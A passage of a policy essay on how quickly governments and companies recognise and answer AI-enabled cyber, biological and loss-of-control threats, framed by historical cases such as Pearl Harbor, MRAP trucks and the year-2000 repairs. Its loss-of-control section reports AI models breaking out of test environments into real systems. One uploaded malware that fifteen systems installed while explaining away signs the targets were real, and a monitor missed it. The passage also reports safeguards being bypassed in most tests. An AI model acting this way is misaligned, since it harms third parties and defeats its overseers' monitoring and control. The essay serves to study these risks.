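| Covid-19 masks | 1 month, at the health department | 7 weeks | About 10 weeks or more to raise 3M's output |
| MRAPs | 7 months | 37 months | 17 months to 6,600 trucks |
| Year-2000 repairs, US government | 7 years | 10 months | 25 months, including uptake |

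How the MRAP delay divides between recognition and decision depends on what officials had to recognize. If they had to recognize that armored Humvees would not be enough, recognition took until mid-2006 and the decision lag was only about seven months. Either way, 44 months passed before the order, and faster factories could not have recovered that time.

### Signals, noise and Pearl Harbor

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American intelligence could read Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) explains why the attack was still a surprise. Signals of the attack were scattered among several agencies, and secrecy rules kept some of them from people who could have used them. They were also mixed with noise, which is evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. The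 signals look obvious today because we know which ones mattered.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why a good signal may not be enough:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if an attack is coming / chance of it if not)

Suppose an officer gives an attack on Hawaii a 2% chance, then receives a report that is five times as likely if an attack is coming. The chance rises to about 9%, so the officer will still expect no attack. A second officer, who has never considered Hawaii a target, will hardly react to the report. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called this second problem "a poverty of expectations".

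A 9% chance of losing a fleet justifies extra patrols. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) make a similar point in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, using a formal model of the Pearl Harbor attack. They find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, though analysts misread it at the time, and that even low probabilities could have helped commanders because the possible losses were so large. In practice, people tend to wait. Schelling wrote, in a passage reprinted by SKMurphy (2018), that people do not act decisively until they are certain the moment has come, and that by then they have usually missed it.

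Noise explains some of the hesitation over Covid-19 in January 2020, when nobody outside China knew how easily the virus spread, but much less of it by late February. It hardly explains the MRAP case, since the commander who asked for the trucks had casualty data and said exactly what he wanted. Schelling's foreword describes that failure better, because it also lists dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

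### Do voters reward preparation?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, blame voters for the American government's spending far more on disaster relief than on preparation. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation, a ratio of about 16 to 1. They compared this spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when federal spending there rose, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

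They measured spending over the three years before each election as ln(dollars per person + 1), so that a few very large payments would not dominate. The coefficient on relief was 0.454. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains

0.454 × ln(11/2) = 0.77 percentage points

That is about $27,000 of relief per extra vote. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval implies a gain of about 0.1 points for the same rise in spending.

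Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparation prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 over the long run. The $7 figure is uncertain because its standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, so the next project may prevent less damage per dollar than past ones.

Voters may simply like receiving money. When Healy and Malhotra split relief into payments to individuals and collective spending such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Levees and warning systems are also collective spending, so the study is weaker evidence that people dislike prevention than its headline finding suggests.

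*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% preferred relief. Respondents, knowing that any extra spending meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. Voters also passed 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

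The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, whereas a real voter may never learn that a nearby levee has been raised. Legislators also misjudge the public, typically thinking that voters care more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a new stockpile, and so gets no credit for it.

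Of the three cases, the empty mask stockpile fits this research best. The year-2000 repairs fit it badly, because a government paid billions for prevention that most voters would never notice. Elections had little direct influence on the Marine officers who dropped the MRAP request.

### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters too often assume people will "sleepwalk" into a disaster they can see coming. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. A frightening prediction may also prove wrong because it prompts people to prevent the disaster.

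The year-2000 problem is one of Schubert's examples. Ed Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70%. He was badly wrong, partly because of the repairs. But the quiet New Year in Italy suggests that the date errors would have done only modest damage anyway, and that he had misjudged the technical problem as well as people's willingness to fix it.

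Schubert accepts that people may sleepwalk into a disaster, and considers this more likely when the disaster comes too fast, is hard to observe, seems less pressing than other concerns, involves conflict or free-riding, or proves technically harder to address than expected. Covid-19 meets at least the first two conditions. The year-2000 problem meets almost none, since it came slowly and each organization could protect itself by repairing its own machines.

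The MRAP case fits less well. The bombs were easy to observe, the technology was decades old, and the Pentagon had years to react. Schubert treats the "actors" in his list as a group that either sees the danger or does not, but in Iraq the people who saw it most clearly could only send requests to others. Commenters on Schubert's essay added the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis as disasters that people failed to avert, but determining how common sleepwalking is would take a representative sample of old warnings, including the many that everyone has forgotten.

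### What makes a threat visible

Harm is the most obvious sign of a threat, but in Iraq it was slow to produce the right defense. By July 2008, roadside bombs accounted for about 75% of American combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, the Pentagon did not send mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) in large numbers until almost five years into the fighting, and then only because Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened. Harm abroad does even less to prompt action. Wuhan's hospitals were overwhelmed in January 2020, but the White House did not declare a national emergency until seven weeks after the city's lockdown, when Americans were already dying.

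Having an identifiable enemy made little difference to how quickly institutions acted. The Pentagon faced one in Iraq and still took 44 months to start the right programme, which was for better-protected vehicles, while the Year 2000 computer repairs went ahead without one. Expert agreement helped only when it reached someone who controlled a budget. Programmers had understood the Year 2000 problem for decades before Congress held a hearing, and American mine specialists had been recommending better-protected vehicles since the early 1990s.

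A fixed date worked best of the four, because only it brought large-scale action before serious harm. Managers knew how much time they had left, and it was obvious who would be to blame if a system failed. Even so, the government left most of the work to the last three years, so a date helps only if it leaves enough time for repairs.

In all three cases, the decision to act depended on whether the danger was visible to someone who could order a defense and expected to be held responsible for failing to. South Korea acted without a fixed date to prepare for, and before the new virus had done much harm there. Its officials had already faced the consequences of a test shortage once, and they had written the emergency rules while they still remembered it.

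## Would AI-enabled threats be seen early enough?

Evidence that AI can help someone do serious harm may arrive in four stages. First, testers show that a model has a dangerous capability. Second, people try to misuse it. Third, an attack or accident does limited harm, and fourth, one does large harm. By December 2026, only the first three had happened. A government that acts on test results may have the whole adaptation buffer ahead of it, while one that waits for large harm has probably used it up.

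The stages can also come out of order. Hackers probe computers constantly, so a disastrous AI-enabled cyberattack would probably follow many small ones, but a biological attack might come with no earlier incident.

### Eight weeks from a test result to an order

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury and warned them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met its own large banks three days later. Within a week, British regulators were in urgent talks with the national cyber security agency, Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) reports. They were all reacting to test results, and no one had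 yet reported an attack using the model.

The danger was recognized this quickly partly because Anthropic had briefed senior American officials before the announcement. Financial regulators also had advantages that the Marines asking for better trucks in Iraq lacked. They already supervised the banks and could summon their chiefs at short notice, and people would blame them if a bank failed. But Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* points out that the April 7 meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. It proposes that regulators decide in advance which test results justify such a meeting and what the banks must do afterwards.

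The White House took longer. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). According to Semafor, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had helped persuade the White House to drop the order, although OpenAI supported it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, note that the draft had disclaimed any power to compel the companies.

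Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. By then Sacks had secured a shorter testing period and kept the scheme voluntary, while others pushed to make it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's own cyber defenses and set up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches. They had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing and provided no new money, but told the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had any to spare.

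The order ended only part of the decision lag because it gave agencies instructions but little funding or legal authority. Agencies finalized the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Even so, the order was a change of direction for an administration that had begun by scrapping its predecessor's AI rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as signs of greater caution. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) identifies the Mythos announcement as a cause of the alarm in Washington. Five months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). This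 limited evidence suggests that the White House responded more strongly to a test result than to an actual attack.

### Cyberattack: many small warnings

Experience with computer security is fairly encouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Companies responded with automated testing, better patching, and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders learned to use them.

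In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of business. Jackson suggests that small accidents could be a good sign, because they show that organizations are learning. But learning takes time, and in tightly connected systems a failure can spread before anyone understands it.

Attempts at misuse are also easy to find, at least for now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking. Anthropic could see them because the attackers were using its service. A developer can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer, so this kind of warning will become scarcer as a given capability spreads.

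In the summer of 2026 there was harm as well as attempts. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began checking its own records on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It found three sets of break-ins the next day, told its testing partner and the victims on July 27, and told the public on July 30.

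That response was fast after OpenAI's disclosure but slow relative to the break-ins, since the earliest of the three dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. The two victims it could reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its files. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which involved break-ins. Someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic found them because it had learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure. Its later search of 481 million records used automatic filters, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

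On September 29 the White House announced another executive order and an accord with six AI companies. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Nextgov/FCW, which published Robles's article, had just reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

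| Evidence | Who acted | What they did | Time since the evidence became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's test results, April 7 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned bank chiefs in private | Same day |
| | Bank of Canada | Met large banks | 3 days |
| | President Trump | Signed an order for voluntary testing | 8 weeks |
| | US agencies | Finalized the testing framework | About 4 months |
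| OpenAI models' break-in, July 21 | Anthropic | Stopped its own cyber tests | 2 days |
| | White House and six companies | Announced a voluntary accord | 10 weeks |

The break-ins may not have prompted the accord in the last row. If they did, real victims in September led to roughly the same response as test results had in the spring.

Software makers with their own staff acted on the evidence much faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because, although they could see the threat, they had too few people to keep up.

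### Biological attack: relying on tests

A failed biological attack may go unrecognized, and the first successful one could be a catastrophe if the pathogen is contagious. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbors complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect had used a strain meant for animal vaccines. Scientists identified the bacteria only in tests that began in 1999 (Takahashi et al., 2004, *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*). By then the sect had killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

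Warning therefore depends heavily on uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model helps people with the tasks a weapon maker would face. One group uses a model and the internet, and a control group uses only the internet. The uplift is the first group's result divided by the second's.

In a trial that Anthropic reported in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for the control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. Experts with only the internet had also tried four of the problem sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

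*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment from the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of harmless tasks with or without AI models. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

| Trial | What participants did | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
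| Anthropic | Wrote a plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.5 | |
| In silico biology tasks | Solved problems on a computer | 4.2 | 2.6–6.9 |
| Laboratory trial | Completed the core tasks in the series | 0.8 | |
| Laboratory trial | Completed a typical single task, by a later estimate | 1.4 | 0.7–2.6 |

The laboratory result is only somewhat reassuring. About four people with AI models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with about five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate. People with AI models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences.

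The gap between the computer and laboratory results fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point that a biological attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment, and needs practical skill that is hard to learn from text. These requirements make an attack less likely and give defenders other places to look for warnings, such as suspicious orders of synthetic DNA.

Laboratory trials tend to lag behind the technology. The results from the summer of 2025 came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A government that insists on laboratory proof will therefore be judging older models than the ones attackers can use.

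Two developers acted without such proof. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger security and stricter filters on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies already had written policies linking levels of risk to safeguards, so they did not have to debate from the beginning which safeguards a given risk called for. South Korea's rules for emergency virus tests had saved time in a similar way.

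The American government responded less. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the rules for screening DNA orders within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The health department began cutting mRNA vaccine work that same month, and there is no sign that the companies' warnings influenced the order or the cuts. Toner had already called for preparations that spring. But *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), observes that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialize.

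### Loss of control: what do the incidents mean?

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models could be an early warning of this danger, or just accidents with a powerful tool. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because somebody had misconfigured the test. In July, Anthropic therefore thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. It changed its mind in a September assessment, which found that the models themselves tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to risk harm to finish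 a task.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this, researchers restarted it at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

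Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It had a record of every step of the break-ins but still needed about six weeks to correct its explanation. In a future incident, officials might have to decide sooner and with less information.

Testing before release had not predicted any of this. Nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behavior was easy to produce once people knew which situation to test. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior.

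Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, coordinate with others or pursue goals beyond the task. That gives skeptics reason to blame badly run tests, but people who fear loss of control can point out that the faults were already known and had become more dangerous as the models improved.

Companies have responded to such incidents in days. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Legislation has moved much more slowly. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later. A New York law on safety frameworks and incident reports takes effect in January 2027.

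The comparison makes the companies look slightly better than they should, because a company can stop its own computers with a single instruction, while a legislature has to write rules for a whole industry. OpenAI's pause did not bind its competitors, and OpenAI alone decided when it would end. OpenAI had announced an earlier pause of some training on August 18, about a month before the next one began. Companies have reacted quickly, but their pauses have been short and have not prevented new incidents.

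### Secrecy and inspection

Outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about. One of the models in Anthropic's July report was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be the first to use their best systems, mainly to speed up their own research. If so, the most important advances could happen inside those companies, where the public has the least access.

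Foreign governments have even more reason to keep quiet about a discovery with military value, so Generous and colleagues warn against being reassured by silence. They want US national laboratories to search on a large scale for threats that AI could create, because no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together might find. Such a search could give warning before an enemy's weapon appears, but it could also produce dangerous knowledge that the laboratories would have to protect.

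Forecasts based on past trends may give little warning of a sudden advance. Between 1994 and 2016, according to Generous and colleagues, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved in 2020.

Even when a developer announces a danger, people may not believe it. Schneier, a well-known security expert, calls the project a fantastic public relations move in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found that Anthropic's public lists did not add up to the 421 fixes it had claimed.

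Skeptics have a point about incentives, because announcing a dangerous capability is not evidence of it if the company would have made the same announcement without it. But Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Outside checks are the best way to test the company's claims without publishing those details, and the checks so far mostly support the company. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Security researchers, nearly all from outside firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious, though it was Anthropic that reported these figures.

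Outside evaluators have recently gained better access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, an independent testing organization, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI reached agreements with four evaluators in November. That month METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so readers have to take part of the finding on trust. But METR was free to say that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which nobody outside the company could otherwise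 have known.

Incident-reporting laws will help less with this kind of secrecy. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the seven months that Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the 2026 break-ins probably would not have met it.

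### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the danger arrives. Waiting is riskier if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

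A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let c be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the threat is real and nobody has taken the precaution, p the chance that the threat is real, and q the chance that a real threat gives clear warning in time. Acting now costs c. Waiting costs, on average,

p × (q × c + (1 − q) × L)

because a timely warning lets the government pay for the precaution later, while a missed one leads to the full loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the threat is real.

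| Loss compared with the cost of the precaution | Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of timely warning is above |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 91% |
| 20 times | 53% |
| 10 times | 0% |

The calculation assumes that the precaution works perfectly whenever the government takes it, which makes waiting look better than it is, because a late defense usually works less well. It also ignores how hard it is to repeal a bad rule, which is a reason to wait. Still, it explains why an official might sensibly act early on one measure and wait on another. Screening DNA orders is cheap compared with a pandemic, and the chance of timely warning of a biological attack is well below 91%. A long halt to AI training would cost far more than screening, so it needs better evidence.

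A government can avoid part of the dilemma by agreeing in advance on a trigger, a test result that would justify an expensive measure, so that it spends less time arguing later. Developers' biological safeguards already work this way, and the proposal for regulators' meetings with banks would extend the idea to government. But a trigger works only if somebody runs the right test, and Anthropic had not thought of the right one for Mythos 5.

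### How much warning to expect

The optimistic case starts with April 2026, when test results were enough to prompt action. A company announced a dangerous capability before criminals had it, and the most powerful financial officials in the United States acted that day. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and they test them for specific dangers. Outside evaluators now work inside some of these companies. If the tests miss a cyberattack threat, small incidents provide another warning. Most of the historical cases began with much worse information. In 2003, for example, American commanders had no measurement of how well insurgents would build roadside bombs a year later.

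One reason for pessimism is that this warning depended on a developer's willingness to give it. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview by withholding the model, and a company close to bankruptcy or a military laboratory might choose differently. Early warning would be harder still in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where models that improve their own successors could go from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of testing. And some of the officials who had the evidence in 2026 weakened the response because they were also worried about losing to China.

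For cyberattacks, optimists have the stronger case that the threat will be recognized early, though so far recognition has led to private warnings and voluntary schemes faster than to binding rules. For biological attacks, trials have shown since 2025 that models help novices plan, but the evidence that they help in a laboratory is still weak, and officials who wait for certainty may not get it until there is an outbreak. Loss of control is the hardest to judge, because developers are still finding out which situations they need to test, and the model under investigation may give a misleading account of what it was doing.

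## Do fast defenses fit into the time that restrictions buy?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but withheld it from public sale. This is the best test so far of how much time a restriction gives defenders. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also turn software flaws into working attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat the two models as similarly capable. If they are right, the restriction gave defenders between four and five months. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests.

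They wrote for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has some reason to stress the danger of open ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. Even on that view, the wait for an open model to match Mythos Preview ended by November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A British government assessment, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that it matches a closed model Anthropic released in June. The buffer for Mythos Preview's skills was therefore probably between four and seven months.

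### The measured gap

Evaluators usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI lists its estimates since 2025 in *Open-weight models*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model from February, but only as good overall as one from December.

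| Tester | Date | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Spatial reasoning | 7 |
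| Barry, for Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | 5 |

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at "at most a few months, not years". They are right that it is not years, but several of these figures are a little longer than "a few months". It is hard to see a trend, because the AI Security Institute's gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, and the two use different tests.

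The gap also only approximates the buffer, because a criminal needs powerful computers to run a large open-weight model. But renting them is cheap, and the AI Security Institute estimates that one attempt at a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Someone who wants to run a model privately on a single consumer graphics chip has to wait longer, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on one such chip caught up with the frontier within a year.

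### Why one skill can spread faster than the average

A general index can understate the gap between models because it averages many tests, including some that no longer separate them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. On three sets of high-school math contest problems, they scored within three points of each other because both got nearly everything right.

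Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models in general. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, as on public ones. Some of the difference may arise because private tests understate open models' abilities. These tests often run open models through outside providers, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score.

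A developer can also train a model for one skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Chinese companies have been tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it trailed them on ExploitBench. In August, the gap may have been gone for finding flaws, though it remained for exploiting them.

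The measurements go out of date quickly too. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Four months later, anyone could download a successor that matched Anthropic's June model.

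The length of the gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving:

lag in months = gap in points / points the frontier gains each month

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported between open models and the frontier corresponded to 8 points on its index, so the frontier was advancing 2 points a month. If it advanced twice as fast and open models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall to two months. But open models might not keep up, and then the gap in points would grow.

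Nobody has published a comparable figure for biology, the skill that people fear most, so any estimate of the buffer there is a guess. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions to see whether it would answer in detail, but did not check the answers for accuracy.

### Five months left

If a buffer lasts 9 months, which is longer than any gap in the table, and those in charge accept the threat at the end of month 4, the inequality R + D + B + U ≤ A leaves 5 months for decision, building and uptake. A change to software or a radio that takes one to three months would fit. A vaccine that takes 11 months to reach its first doses, as in 2020, would be 6 months late. The Army's replacement Stingers, whose production line had closed, were due 52 months after the invasion of Ukraine. A defense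 that slow would arrive almost four years late.

The next table varies both the buffer and the date of recognition. Each entry is the last month in which officials could recognize the threat and still have the defense ready in time.

| Defense | Months needed after acceptance | 5-month buffer | 9-month buffer | 18-month buffer | 36-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to software or a radio | 3 | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 15 | Month 33 |
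| Vaccine, first doses | 11 | Too late | Too late | Month 7 | Month 25 |
| Vaccine, 70% of adults | 18.5 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Month 17 |
| Repair of a government's computers, as before 2000 | 35 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Month 1 |
| Missiles from a closed line | 52 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

In the inequality, accepting the threat a month sooner helps exactly as much as a month of extra buffer. But earlier recognition can recover only the months lost to disbelief, which is four in this example. That is usually enough for software, so late recognition is the main risk for officials who can rely on quick fixes. For a vaccine, a 9-month buffer is 2 months too short even with instant recognition, and if recognition comes in month 4, the buffer would have to be 15 months. Neither instant recognition nor a 15-month buffer would be enough for the missiles.

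The vaccine figures are also optimistic, because the 11 months in 2020 are counted from when the virus's genome was known. If an AI model can help someone make a dangerous virus, defenders know a threat exists but not which virus to expect, so they can't start developing a specific vaccine during the buffer. They can use the time to screen DNA orders, buy masks and prepare trials. But the year-2000 figure is too pessimistic, because agencies had a distant deadline and no reason to finish early.

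The three-month figure for software assumes that one organization controls the machines. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use flaws for which the victim has not installed an existing fix. Companies often have to test a fix before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require shutting something down.

Publishing a fix also limits the time defenders have to install it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this against six successive versions of Firefox before the fixes reached users. Each success took under two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, although preparing the experiment cost over $100,000. The same approach failed against Chrome. Both browsers now update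 every week, which is very fast by the standards of a hospital or a power company but still slower than the attack. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install.

In the months after April 2026, the restriction gave defenders a useful head start but ended before they had finished. People recognized the danger almost immediately, yet the volunteers who maintain open-source software soon fell far behind on repairs. In late October, after GLM-5.3's release and a wave of critical disclosures, emergency responders were badly stretched. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now patching, but expects the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

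Governments could try to lengthen the buffer, as Toner suggests, but extending it from about six months to the 15 that the vaccine needs would be much harder. Kapoor and Narayanan think holding capabilities back for long would require licensing, limits on open-weight releases and even limits on paid access to closed models. The open-weight models that ended the 2026 buffer came from Chinese companies, so an American licensing law would not have stopped them.

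### What AI does for the defenders

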